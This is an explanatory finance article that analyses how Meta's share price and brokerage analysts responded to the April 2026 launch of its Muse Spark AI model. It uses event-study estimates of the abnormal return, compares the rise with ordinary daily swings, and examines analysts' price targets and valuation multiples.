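# How investors and analysts reacted to Meta's Muse Spark launch in April 2026

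## What Meta launched and what investors expected

Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released the artificial intelligence model Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. It was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI division that Meta formed in June 2025 under Alexandr Wang. Meta's shares closed about 6.5 percent higher on the day of the release, partly because the whole market rose, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts Muse Spark multimodal reasoning model* (2026).

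Shareholders had waited most of a year for the new division to release something they could judge. Meta had paid billions of dollars to assemble the team and planned to spend more than $100 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips. Its previous model had been an embarrassment, and less than four weeks before the launch the press had reported that the next one was late and behind its rivals.

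### The model

Muse Spark is a large language model, the kind of system that powers chatbots such as ChatGPT. It takes in text, images and speech and answers in text, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*. It is Meta's first reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in steps before answering. Users can pick a quick mode or a slower, more thorough one. Another setting, Contemplating mode, has several AI agents work on parts of a question at the same time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives the example of planning a family holiday in Florida, with one agent drafting the itinerary, another comparing Orlando with the Keys, and a third looking for children's activities.

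Most of the uses Meta advertised were everyday tasks. A user could photograph a shelf of airport snacks and ask which had the most protein, or ask for clothing ideas based on what people post on Meta's apps. Meta particularly emphasized health questions, and had worked with more than 1,000 physicians to prepare training data for them.

Meta called Muse Spark "small and fast by design" and said that larger models were in development. An executive told Axios that it did not set a new state of the art, and in a longer technical post, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta acknowledged gaps in coding and in long tasks that a model carries out on its own. In Meta's own benchmark results, Muse Spark came close to the leading models but did not consistently beat them. The day before the launch, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as too powerful for general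 release.

At launch, Muse Spark was available for free in the Meta AI app and on the meta.ai website, which Reuters' *Meta unveils first AI model from costly superintelligence team* (2026) described as "lightly used". It was due to reach WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Meta's smart glasses, which together have billions of users, "in the coming weeks". On 12 May Meta announced that the model was starting to reach the apps, and that the Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses would get it gradually in the United States and Canada. So on launch day investors were reacting to a product that most of Meta's users would not get for at least another month.

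Meta gave outside developers very little access to Muse Spark. It offered an API, the connection through which other companies' software can send requests to a model, but only as a private preview for selected partners. Unlike Meta's earlier Llama models, which anyone could download, run on their own machines and modify, Muse Spark stayed on Meta's computers, although the company hoped to open-source later versions. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, pointed out that this made it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, which outsiders can at least buy access to. Muse Spark would therefore at first have to make money through Meta's own services, which depend on advertising, the source of about 97 percent of the company's revenue. Nusca (2026), in *Meta takes the wraps off Muse Spark*, read the launch as a promise of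 more engagement and better-targeted ads.

### From Llama 4 to Avocado

Expectations were low largely because of Llama 4, which Meta released on 5 April 2025. Meta claimed that Maverick, the mid-sized version, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks, but users and independent testers found it mediocre or worse. According to *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026), the gap arose because Meta had tuned special versions of the model to do well on prominent benchmarks, reported those scores, and then released different versions to the public. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". A year later, Kahn still qualified Muse Spark's good scores with the condition that independent experts could reproduce them.

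Meta released no further language model for twelve months, not even Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest of the family, which it had previewed. Instead, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg rebuilt the AI organisation. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake in Scale AI, a start-up that labels data for training AI models. Meta made the deal mainly to hire Wang, Scale AI's 28-year-old chief executive, who became Meta's first chief AI officer.

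Meta then offered one 24-year-old researcher $250 million, including $100 million in the first year, and pay packages for engineers were in the mid-tens of millions, according to *New York Times* reporting that Williams cites. By August the company had hired more than 50 researchers and begun work on a model code-named Avocado. In October it laid off 600 people from its older AI units. By the end of December the team had finished pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data.

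On a call with investors in January 2026, Zuckerberg promised a "major AI acceleration" for the year, as Fortune (2026) reported. He also said that the first models would be good but would matter more for showing "the rapid trajectory that we're on".

In mid-March *The New York Times* reported that Meta had delayed Avocado from that month to at least May. In internal tests the model had done better than Google's year-old Gemini 2.5 but worse than Gemini 3.0, released in November. An extract in Slashdot's *Meta Delays Rollout of New AI Model After Performance Concerns* adds that the leaders of Meta's AI division had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini to run Meta's own products, but had not reached a decision. According to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*, the model did poorly in reasoning, programming and writing. The talk of licensing was probably worse for shareholders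 than the delay, because it raised the possibility that after all the hiring Meta would have to rent a model from Google, its largest competitor in advertising.

The shares closed 3.8 percent lower on 13 March, which took roughly $60 billion off the company's market value. Earlier that day they had been down more than 4 percent, the most since the previous October (Suresh, 2026, *META Shares Slip Most In 4 Months After Reported AI Model Delay*). They had also lost 2.5 percent the day before, so the reported delay may not explain the whole drop. Still, the drop is the best evidence from before the launch that news about this one model could move the share price.

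Muse Spark came out on 8 April, at least three weeks before the date in the newspaper report. Reuters described it as part of a family of models that Meta called Avocado internally. That description doesn't make clear whether Muse Spark was the model that had disappointed in the March tests or another from the same family.

### The spending and the share price

In its annual results, Meta (2026) reported that its capital spending, the money it puts into long-lived assets, rose from $39.2 billion in 2024 to $72.2 billion in 2025. It forecast between $115 billion and $135 billion for 2026. The increase had already reduced free cash flow, the cash from operations that remains after capital spending. Meta's operations produced $115.8 billion in 2025, which left $43.6 billion after capital spending, down from $52.1 billion in 2024. Analysts expected free cash flow of less than $8 billion for 2026,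 according to a Bloomberg News article that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished nine days before the launch.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft were also spending heavily on data centres, but they could rent the capacity to other companies through their cloud businesses. Meta had no cloud business, as Barchart pointed out in March, so it had no direct way to earn the money back. It had to recoup its investment through better advertising or through new products, which would need a competent model.

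Investors were already nervous about Meta's spending in October 2025. On the evening of 29 October, Meta raised and narrowed its spending forecast for that year to between $70 billion and $72 billion, and said the 2026 figure would be "notably larger". The next day its shares fell 11.3 percent, their biggest one-day drop in three years. Zuckerberg defended the spending by saying "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting", according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025).

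Three months later Meta put a number on "notably larger", and its shares jumped 10.4 percent. The midpoint of the new spending forecast was 73 percent above the 2025 figure, which was hardly the restraint investors had seemed to want in October. But shareholders would accept very large spending as long as they could see a return. Revenue for the quarter was $59.9 billion, above the $58.4 billion analysts had expected, and the sales forecast was strong enough to suggest that AI was already improving the advertising business.

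That mood did not last. The closing prices below are from Stock Alarm, except the 31 December price, which is from TensorWave Stock Dashboard.

| Date | Close | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $660.09 | End of the year |
| 29 January 2026 | $738.31 | Day after the annual results and spending forecast |
| 12 March 2026 | $638.18 | Day before the fall on the Avocado report |
| 13 March 2026 | $613.71 | Avocado report |
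| 27 March 2026 | $525.72 | End of the week of the jury verdicts |
| 7 April 2026 | $575.05 | Day before the launch |

The steepest part of the decline came with two court losses in late March and had little to do with Muse Spark. A jury in New Mexico found that Meta had misled teenagers about the safety of its social networks, and Meta and Google's parent Alphabet lost a trial over social-media addiction. Some investors began to compare Meta with the tobacco industry. By the eve of the launch, the lawsuits and the AI spending had both become what market professionals call overhangs, known worries that hold a share price down until they are resolved. A new model could help only with the worry about spending. The shares had risen about 9 percent from their March low but were still down 13 percent for the year and 28 percent below the record high of August 2025.

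### How a share price reflects expectations

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits. Its price is roughly what buyers and sellers agree those profits are worth today, so it already reflects what they expect. News moves the price according to how much it differs from those expectations.

As a hypothetical example, suppose investors think a company's next model is equally likely to be a flop, which would make the share worth $540, or decent, which would make it worth $620. The share will trade at about $580, halfway between the two. If the model turns out to be decent, the price rises 7 percent to $620, even if three competitors have better models. Had investors been 90 percent sure of a decent model, the share would already have traded at $612, and the same launch would have added little more than 1 percent.

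Shares can also fall on good news if investors expected more. On the day Meta's stock fell in October 2025, American shares fell too, even though a trade meeting between the American and Chinese presidents had gone reasonably well. "Fine isn't good enough given the expectations going in," the economist Brian Jacobsen said in AP's *US stocks sink as Wall Street sees both good and bad* (2025).

Almost any rise in a share price can be attributed afterwards to low expectations, because nobody can directly observe what investors expected. For Muse Spark, the poor reception of Llama 4, the reported delay and the share price fall on 13 March were all on record before the launch, so the explanation doesn't depend only on hindsight.

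### Analysts, price targets and earnings multiples

Much of the published reaction to the launch came from brokerage analysts. They work for banks and brokers, study a group of companies and write notes for clients, who buy and sell the shares. An analyst usually gives each share a rating, in effect buy, hold or sell, and a price target, the price they expect it to reach in about a year.

At the end of March, 72 of the 80 analysts that Bloomberg tracked rated Meta a buy and one rated it a sell, Advisor Perspectives reported. They had remained positive through a month in which the company lost $310 billion of market value. With nine in ten analysts already recommending the shares, another buy rating is much less informative than a change in ratings or price targets and the reasons for it.

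The average price target for Meta implied a rise of 61 percent over twelve months, the largest since 2022. A falling share price increases the implied rise even if analysts don't change their targets. In early April, the average target on TensorWave Stock Dashboard was about $862, which was 61 percent above the closing price on 30 March but 17 percent above the January peak.

At the end of March, Meta's shares traded at around 16 times the profit per share that analysts forecast for the next twelve months. This price-earnings ratio was Meta's lowest in three years and the lowest among the "Magnificent Seven", a nickname for seven very large American technology companies.

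A share price can rise because investors expect higher profits or because they become willing to pay more for the profits they already expected. If Meta's shares went from 16 to 17 times the same expected earnings, their price would rise by about 6 percent with no change in profit forecasts. Analysts call a lasting increase in the price-to-earnings ratio a re-rating.

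## How much of the share price rise came from Muse Spark

Meta's shares rose $37.37 on 8 April, from $575.05 to $612.42, adding about $94 billion to the company's market value. About half of that rise would be expected given how well the whole market did that day. The other half, roughly 3 percent or $40 billion to $50 billion, is a reasonable estimate of what Muse Spark was worth to shareholders that day. This estimate is shaky because Meta's shares quite often move by 3 percent for other reasons.

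### The session of 8 April

Most of the gain probably came before Meta announced the model. The shares opened at $606.00, 5.4 percent above the previous close, according to Stock Alarm. Trading in New York starts at 9:30 am, and the timestamp on Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) converts to 12:14 pm New York time. This suggests that Meta announced the model around midday, more than two hours after the opening jump.

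News reports put the rise at 6, 7 or 9 percent because journalists checked the price at different times. Bloomberg reported 6 percent. The Deccan Herald wrote that the shares "extended gains" to nearly 7 percent, which confirms that they were already up before the news. *Meta stock rockets 9% after unveiling new AI model 'Muse Spark'* (Roshan, 2026) reported a gain of around 9 percent at 1:05 pm. The shares peaked at $629.95, up 9.5 percent, and had lost about a third of the gain by the close.

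Roshan also called the rise Meta's sharpest since January. That was true at lunchtime, but the shares closed up 6.5 percent, slightly less than their 6.7 percent gain on 31 March.

| Date | Open | Low | High | Close | Change in closing price | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | $572.48 | $564.76 | $575.23 | $575.05 | +0.4% | 9.6 million |
| 8 April | $606.00 | $591.83 | $629.95 | $612.42 | +6.5% | 32.0 million |
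| 9 April | $626.97 | $623.00 | $637.50 | $628.39 | +2.6% | 19.0 million |

Investors traded more than three times as many Meta shares on 8 April as the day before, and about twice the average of 16.3 million reported in CapEdge's *Meta Platforms, Inc. Share Price*. Trading across all American exchanges was only 6 percent above its recent average, according to Culp and Agarwal's *US STOCKS-Wall Street ends sharply higher on US-Iran ceasefire* (2026), so something about Meta in particular had caught investors' attention. We can't tell from trading volume how much of the price rise this caused, because heavy trading can accompany large or small price moves.

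### The ceasefire rally

The United States and Iran had agreed to a two-week ceasefire the evening before. Their war had begun on 28 February with American and Israeli strikes and had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil. President Donald Trump had given Iran until 8 pm on 7 April to reopen the strait or face strikes on its bridges and power plants. He accepted a deal brokered by Pakistan less than two hours before the deadline (Roytburg, 2026, *From brinkmanship to TACO*). The stock market had closed at 4 pm, so regular trading could not reflect the news until the next morning.

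In response, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed up 2.51 percent, and the Nasdaq Composite, which has a larger share of technology companies, rose 2.80 percent. The price of American crude oil fell 16.4 percent. European shares had their best day in a year, and the cruise operator Carnival gained 11.2 percent on the prospect of cheaper fuel.

In the ceasefire rally, Amazon rose 3.5 percent and Tesla fell 1 percent, according to Briefing.com's *Risk-on rally follows Iran ceasefire, oil pulls back sharply* (2026). The other Magnificent Seven stocks all rose, Meta the most, according to Sherwood News' *Stocks climb and oil plunges on US-Iran ceasefire* (2026).

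The simplest evidence that Muse Spark helped is that Meta's shares rose more than those of its peers. But the main index of semiconductor shares rose 6.3 percent, almost as much as Meta, as investors regained their enthusiasm for AI companies in general. Some of Meta's gain may therefore have come from that enthusiasm rather than from Muse Spark.

### Calculating the abnormal return

Economists use a method called an event study to separate a company's own news from the movement of the market. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, a standard guide to the method, defines the abnormal return as the actual return minus the return one would have expected without the event. In the most common version, the expected return depends on the market:

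**Abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)**

Beta measures how strongly a share usually responds to the market. A share with a beta of 1.3 tends to rise 1.3 percent when the market rises 1 percent. Alpha is the share's average return on days when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from a period before the event, such as the previous 120 trading days, so that the event doesn't distort the estimates.

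The quickest calculation sets alpha to zero and beta to one, which means subtracting the market's return from Meta's. For 8 April, this leaves a gain of 4.0 percent using the S&P 500 and 3.7 percent using the Nasdaq. MacKinlay recommends this shortcut only when necessary, because it can introduce bias. In Meta's case, it overstates Muse Spark's effect because Meta's shares usually move more than the market.

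A week before the launch, Stock Analysis' *Meta Platforms, Inc. (META)* listed a beta of 1.28. Multiplying that by the S&P 500's 2.51 percent gain gives an expected rise of 3.2 percent, which leaves an abnormal return of 3.3 percent. This result depends on the period used to estimate beta. In late January, ChartExchange's *Meta Platforms, Inc. Class A Common Stock* listed betas from 1.36, based on six months of trading, to 1.52, based on three years.

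Including alpha, the part of a stock's average daily return that market moves don't explain, would make little difference to the abnormal return. Meta's shares lost about 0.1 percent a day on average over the 52 trading days before the launch. Even if none of that decline came from the market, accounting for it would add only 0.1 percentage points to the abnormal return.

Multiplying these percentages by Meta's value before the launch converts them into dollars. Meta had about 2.52 billion shares, according to CapEdge, worth $1.45 trillion at $575.05 each.

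| Method | Expected rise | Abnormal return | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the S&P 500's return | 2.5% | 4.0% | $58 billion |
| Subtract the Nasdaq's return | 2.8% | 3.7% | $54 billion |
| Beta of 1.28 (Stock Analysis) | 3.2% | 3.3% | $48 billion |
| Beta of 1.41 (ChartExchange, one year) | 3.5% | 3.0% | $43 billion |
| Beta of 1.52 (ChartExchange, three years) | 3.8% | 2.7% | $39 billion |

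The market's rise would explain all of Meta's only if Meta had a beta of about 2.6, far above any of these estimates. But beta measures a share's average response to market moves, and a ceasefire is unusual news. Mike Dickson of Horizon Investments told Culp and Agarwal that the relief was showing up in the "hardest-hit areas of the market". Meta's shares had fallen a long way since January, partly because of the court verdicts, so they may have rebounded more strongly than their beta would predict.

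This is more plausible because Meta's shares also rose 6.7 percent on 31 March, without a new model. StockStory (2026) attributed that gain to comments by Trump, though it put the gain at only 3.2 percent. Morgan Stanley had also just recommended the shares as a "top pick". Meta's shares therefore rose more than 6 percent twice within six trading sessions, and only the second rise involved Muse Spark.

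An abnormal return also includes the effect of any other news about the company. StockStory also attributed the rise on 8 April to excitement over new Ray-Ban smart glasses, but Meta had announced those a week earlier, so they're an unlikely cause. TMGM's *Meta’s Self-Developed AI Model “Muse Spark” Officially Released, Up Nearly 10%* cited OpenAI's closure of its video tool Sora, which had threatened to compete with Meta for short-video advertising. The formula can't divide the remaining 3 percent among such explanations.

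### What the time of the announcement adds

The ceasefire came overnight and Muse Spark came out around midday, so intraday price movements provide a second estimate of Muse Spark's effect that doesn't rely on beta.

The S&P 500 jumped by about 165 points in the morning, according to Roytburg, and closed up 166, so it made almost no net gain over the rest of the day. Meta's shares rose 1.1 percent between the open and the close, from $606.00 to $612.42, a gain worth about $16 billion. On this measure, Muse Spark's contribution looks much smaller. With a beta of 1.28, the market accounts for 3.2 percentage points of Meta's 5.4 percent opening jump. Under the formula, the other 2 or so points count as a response to Meta's own news, even though that news had not yet come out.

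The opening price isn't an ideal starting point, however, because the shares moved during the morning. Their low for the day was $591.83, 2.9 percent above the previous close and close to what the market's rise alone would have produced. If that low came just before the announcement, the shares rose 3.5 percent between the announcement and the close, adding $52 billion to Meta's market value.

The shares closed 3.5 percent above their low for the session, so they cannot have risen more than that between the announcement and the close. The launch could account for a larger gain only if some investors had learned of it in advance and bought at the opening. The abnormal return of about 3 percent is just under the 3.5 percent limit. If the shares were already up 5 or 6 percent when Meta made the announcement, they rose closer to 1 percent between then and the close.

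The brief peak gain of 9.5 percent is harder to interpret, but it suggests that some buyers initially thought the model was worth much more. The Nasdaq's gain slipped from 3.3 percent when Roshan wrote at 1:05 pm to 2.8 percent at the close, so a weaker market explains only a small part of Meta's retreat from the peak.

### How the rise compares with ordinary swings

An abnormal return is strong evidence only if it is large compared with the share's usual movements. The standard deviation of Meta's daily returns, a common measure of their typical size, was about 2.8 percent over the 52 trading days before the launch. It was about 2.1 percent without two exceptional days, the jump after the annual results in January and the 8 percent fall on 26 March.

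Option prices give a similar figure. Options are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price, and they cost more when traders expect bigger swings. In April, Meta's options implied an average annual volatility of 43.2 percent, according to Options Analysis Suite's *META Options History* (2026). That works out at about 2.7 percent a day.

An abnormal return of 3.3 percent is 1.2 to 1.6 times a typical daily swing. Researchers usually want a ratio of about two before they call a result statistically significant. A more careful test would also remove the market's influence from the earlier returns, which would make the typical swing somewhat smaller and the ratio a little higher. A typical swing changed Meta's market value by about $40 billion, roughly the same as the estimated effect of Muse Spark.

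*Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies* finds that the standard test performs poorly when there is only one company and one event. It proposes comparing the abnormal return directly with the abnormal returns on earlier days. As a rough version of that comparison, using ordinary returns, Meta's shares rose by more than 3.3 percent on three of the 52 trading days before the launch. A rise of this size was therefore unusual, but it happened about once every 17 trading days.

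Muse Spark may have raised Meta's share price even though the abnormal return was not statistically significant. Brav and Heaton (2015), in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation*, criticise American courts for treating insignificant results as evidence of no effect in fraud cases, where a single company's share price is often the main evidence. When a share price usually swings widely, a test can miss an important effect. With a standard deviation of 2.8 percent, Meta's abnormal return would have had to reach about 5.5 percent, or $80 billion, to be significant. If Muse Spark added 3.3 percent, a test like this would detect it only a little more than one time in five.

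Event studies can also overstate the effect. *Is the Event Study Methodology Reliable In Securities Litigation?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015), by the same two authors, gives the example of news that truly lowers a share price by 2 percent when only falls of 2.94 percent or more count as significant. The test will detect the news only on days when something else pushes the price down as well, so the falls it detects will be too large on average. A similar problem arises with product launches if people mostly study the ones that coincided with a big jump in the share price.

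### The second day and the CoreWeave deal

Meta's shares rose another 2.6 percent on 9 April to $628.39, which was 9.3 percent above their price before the launch. In *Meta Comes Out Swinging With Muse Spark*, Versace (2026) reported a two-day gain of more than 10 percent, but that was at 1:50 pm, before the shares slipped back.

Muse Spark may explain only part of the second day's rise. Investors had had an evening to try the model and read about it, but that morning CoreWeave (2026), a company that rents out computing power for AI, also announced that Meta would pay it about $21 billion for capacity through December 2032, on top of a $14.2 billion agreement from the previous September. Versace credited the rise to both the Muse Spark launch and the new CoreWeave deal.

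The price record can't show how much of the rise came from Muse Spark and how much from the CoreWeave deal. The shares opened at $626.97 on 9 April, with nearly all of the day's gain already made. *Meta, CoreWeave deepen AI cloud partnership with fresh $21 billion deal* (Singh, 2026) is timestamped 6:08 am, so investors knew about the deal before the market opened. They had also had the night to think about Muse Spark.

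It is unclear whether the deal should have raised Meta's share price. More computing power would help the company train and run its models, but it was another large expense, and investors had reacted badly to Meta's spending plans in October. If the new capacity runs from 2027 to 2032, as Versace expected, it will cost an average of $3.5 billion a year. Meta already planned to spend more than $100 billion in 2026, so the deal probably had only a modest effect either way. CoreWeave's own shares were down 3.4 percent in the morning and up by the early afternoon.

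Event studies often include the day after an announcement, partly because companies release news after the market closes, as MacKinlay explains. Muse Spark came out with several hours of trading left, so a second day is less necessary here. Adding it would also raise the typical swing from 2.8 percent to about 4 percent. The estimate for 8 April alone is therefore better, though it leaves out anything investors learned overnight.

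### Evidence from other AI releases

Researchers normally deal with random price swings by averaging over many events. MacKinlay warns that a test based on one event is unlikely to be useful, and shows the advantage of a larger sample using 600 earnings announcements by 30 big American companies. On the days of the 189 announcements that beat expectations, the shares' abnormal return averaged 0.97 percent, with a standard error of 0.10. For any one of those announcements, random variation of around 1.4 percent would have been enough to hide the effect.

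Meta has released too few models for a study like that, but Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) pooled 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. They ranked listed companies by AI exposure, meaning how closely their share prices followed growth in the use of AI models. Over the five days around a release, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7 percent, or 0.9 percent after adjustment for other known influences on returns. Their share data ended in March 2026, so Muse Spark isn't in the sample.

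The study makes it more believable that a new model can move share prices noticeably. But it compares broad groups of companies, not the developer's own shares before and after a release, so it isn't a direct benchmark for Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers, had no listed shares at the time.

Studying more releases doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) looked at 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, including Meta's Llama models. Bond yields tended to fall around the release of proprietary models and rise around the release of models that anyone could download. Shares of American technology companies also showed hints of a pattern, but Björkegren considered those results too noisy to support much confidence.

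Meta's shares have also moved when other companies released models. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) reports that they rose 1.9 percent around the market's reaction to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and fell 5.2 percent around the release of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Taboga did not treat either figure as the effect of the model. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and the war between the United States and Iran, which had eased on 8 April, had flared up again in July.

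Two of Taboga's observations also apply to Muse Spark. Other news can hide part of a model's effect as well as exaggerate it, so Muse Spark may have accounted for more than the 3 percent left over on 8 April. Investors may have marked Meta down a little because of Anthropic's announcement the day before. The market can also react days after a release. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after people had seen usage figures and outside analyses. Muse Spark began to reach Meta's main apps only in May, after a month of other news had affected the share price.

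## Why most brokerage analysts welcomed the launch

Most brokerage analysts who wrote about Muse Spark between 8 and 10 April were pleased with it. Business Insider's *Wall Street analysts are gushing over Meta's Muse Spark AI model* named JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America among the firms with favourable notes. But these analysts mostly repeated price targets they had set before the launch, and a few other firms cut theirs the same week.

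The analysts had three main arguments. The launch ended the fear of a long delay. It might also lead investors to pay more for each dollar of Meta's earnings, as they had done with Alphabet when Google's Gemini models improved. And better models could bring in more money from advertising and shopping.

### Ratings and price targets

The table shows where the main firms stood just after the launch. Bank of America's figures come from *Time To Buy META Stock?* (Malik, 2026), JPMorgan's from Lapshin of the news site Oninvest, and Morgan Stanley's from Stock Analysis. Brokers rate a share "overweight" or "outperform" when they expect it to do better than its peers or the market, so in practice both terms mean much the same as "buy".

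| Firm | Rating | Target | Rise implied from $612.42 | Age of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Buy | $885 | 45% | January 2026 |
| Piper Sandler | Overweight | $880 | 44% | January 2026 |
| Citi | Buy | $850 | 39% | Same figure in October 2025 |
| Mizuho | Outperform | $850 | 39% | January 2026 |
| Morningstar | Four stars out of five | $850 (fair value) | 39% | Before the launch |
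| JPMorgan | Overweight | $825 | 35% | January 2026 |
| Morgan Stanley | Overweight | $775 | 27% | 30 March 2026 |

Morningstar is a research firm, not a broker, and its fair value is an estimate of what the shares are worth now rather than a forecast of their price in a year.

*Top Wall Street analysts are gushing over Meta's Muse Spark AI model*, a summary of the Business Insider article, gives Citi's price target as $850, about 48 percent above Thursday's share price. But $850 was 48 percent above Tuesday's close of $575.05 and only 35 percent above Thursday's. The target itself is probably right, since TipRanks reported the same figure and a buy rating from Citi in October 2025.

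Bank of America, JPMorgan and Mizuho had all set their price targets in late January, just after Meta's annual results, when the shares closed at $738. At that price, Bank of America's $885 target implied a 20 percent rise. By the close on 8 April, the same target implied a 45 percent rise because the shares had fallen.

Analysts often set a target by forecasting earnings per share and multiplying by the price-earnings ratio they think investors will pay. JPMorgan's later target of $725, for example, was about 21 times the $34.01 a share it expected Meta to earn in 2027, according to the Miami Herald's *JPMorgan downgrades Meta stock* (2026). An unchanged target therefore suggests that Muse Spark didn't change either number much. Unlike investors, the analysts had not lost confidence since January. They may have assumed since then that Meta would produce a competent model, or they may have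 thought it was too early to estimate what this one would earn. Either way, their notes are weak evidence that the model made Meta more valuable than they had previously thought.

Erste Group, an Austrian bank, lowered its forecast for 2027 earnings slightly after the launch, from $34.33 to $34.28 a share. It kept its hold rating, according to MarketBeat's *Rosenblatt Securities Lowers Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Price Target to $1,015.00*. The research firm CFRA, however, upgraded the shares to "strong buy", citing Meta's faster progress in AI, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CFRA Just Upgraded Meta to Strong Buy* (2026).

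### The firms that cut their targets

Wells Fargo cut its price target from $856 to $765 on 2 April, before the launch, because it had become more cautious about the economy, according to South (2026), in *Meta Platforms Price Target Trimmed by Wells Fargo*. KeyBanc cut its target from $855 to $760 on 9 April, the day after Muse Spark came out, according to MarketBeat's *KeyCorp Issues Pessimistic Forecast for Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Stock Price*. Both firms kept their overweight ratings.

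More price target cuts followed. Rosenblatt lowered its unusually high target from $1,144 to $1,015 on 9 April, Wolfe Research went from $850 to $800 the next day, and Stifel went from $820 to $805 on 13 April. Every change after the launch was a cut in the count given by MarketBeat's *Meta's Muse Spark Model* (2026), which attributed the cuts to causes other than the launch. Rosenblatt's reasoning is consistent with that, since the firm called Muse Spark "an encouraging development" but worried that the Iran war would raise petrol prices and lead advertisers to spend less.

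UBS raised its price target for Meta from $872 to $908 on 21 April, nearly two weeks after the launch, because it thought AI was speeding up the growth of Meta's advertising business.

Analysts' average price target for Meta hardly moved in the week of the release. It was $861.76 on 2 April, according to South, and $860.25 in 24/7 Wall St.'s report on CFRA eight days later. If Muse Spark raised some analysts' estimates of Meta's value, worries about advertising offset the increase.

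### Relief that the wait was over

Citi thought the launch had removed a major overhang, the expectation of a delay. Bank of America noted that the model had arrived sooner than the press had predicted. Mizuho took the early release as a sign that Meta could compete in advanced AI, and liked that it came before the company's first-quarter results, according to Benzinga.

This argument holds only if investors expected a delay and that expectation was holding the price down. There is decent evidence for both. Meta lost roughly $60 billion of market value in March after *The New York Times* reported a delay to at least May. The abnormal return on 8 April was worth $40 billion to $50 billion, so the launch may have reversed most of that loss. But both figures also include the effects of other news, and their similarity could be a coincidence.

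Meta had originally planned to release Muse Spark in March, so the April launch was "ahead of schedule" only compared with the later date in the newspaper report.

A bigger weakness is that the March report was about poor test results as well as timing. The April release proved that Meta had a model it was willing to publish, but investors still had to find out how good it was. If Meta had released the disappointing version, the delay would have ended, but the more serious worry about the model's quality would have remained.

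Relief at the launch could also only restore what the shares had lost to fear of a delay. Even if that loss was the full $60 billion, it was about 4 percent of Meta's market value, far less than the rises of 27 to 45 percent that the price targets implied. Meta also still faced the lawsuits and the spending.

### The comparison with Alphabet

Justin Post of Bank of America saw Muse Spark as the first major step in a series of models. He thought Meta might follow Alphabet, whose shares had recovered when its AI improved faster than investors expected. Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley made the same comparison. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan emphasised that each generation of Meta's models would build on the one before and that the company was already developing larger ones.

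Analysts who argued for a re-rating of Meta's shares assumed that the shares were cheap because investors doubted the company's AI, that better models had solved the same problem at Alphabet, and that Muse Spark was the start of similar progress.

Post's valuation shows how much a re-rating could be worth. At $625, Meta's shares cost about 18 times their expected 2027 earnings, compared with about 20 times for the S&P 500. Dividing $625 by 18 gives earnings of about $34.70 a share, close to the forecasts from Erste and JPMorgan. If investors paid the index's multiple for those earnings, the share price would be:

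**$34.70 × 20 = $694**

That is 11 percent above $625, but only about a quarter of the way to Post's $885 target. At $885, Meta would trade at more than 25 times the same earnings.

The target is less extreme than this makes it look, because it is for the share price a year later. By April 2027, investors will be paying more attention to 2028 earnings. In July, analysts expected Meta's earnings per share to grow 19 percent in 2027, according to Webull (2026). Another 19 percent growth in 2028 would bring earnings per share to about $41.40.

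| Multiple | Price on 2027 earnings of $34.70 | Price on 2028 earnings of $41.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (Meta in April) | $625 | $745 |
| 20 (S&P 500 in April) | $694 | $828 |
| 21.4 | $743 | $886 |

On these assumptions, the shares would rise almost exactly to JPMorgan's target of $825 if Meta's multiple matched the index's. Reaching Bank of America's target would require a multiple slightly above the index's. Even if the multiple didn't change, the shares would rise to $745, so profit growth alone could account for nearly half of the rise Post expected. Analysts were forecasting most of that growth before Muse Spark existed.

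There was also a good reason for Meta to trade at a lower multiple than the market. Accountants spread the cost of a data centre over the years a company uses it, so heavy spending reduces cash immediately and earnings only gradually. Analysts expected Meta's free cash flow to be less than $8 billion in 2026, while their forecasts for earnings per share implied a total profit of around $74 billion. Investors who care about cash may have considered 18 times earnings quite expensive.

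The comparison with Alphabet has a similar problem. Lapshin notes that Google puts Gemini into its own products and also sells access to it through its cloud division. Alphabet therefore had a direct source of revenue from its models that Meta lacked in April, and better models alone may not have persuaded investors to pay more for Alphabet's shares. The comparison also relies on a single company, which analysts chose because it had recovered.

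Still, the potential gain was large. In late May, Alphabet traded at 29 times its earnings over the past year and Meta at 22 times, according to MarketBeat. At Alphabet's multiple, Meta's shares would have cost about $804 instead of $610. This comparison is rough because one-off items can distort past earnings, but it suggests that Meta's shares would reach the average target of around $840 only if investors valued the company about as highly as Alphabet or its profits grew a lot.

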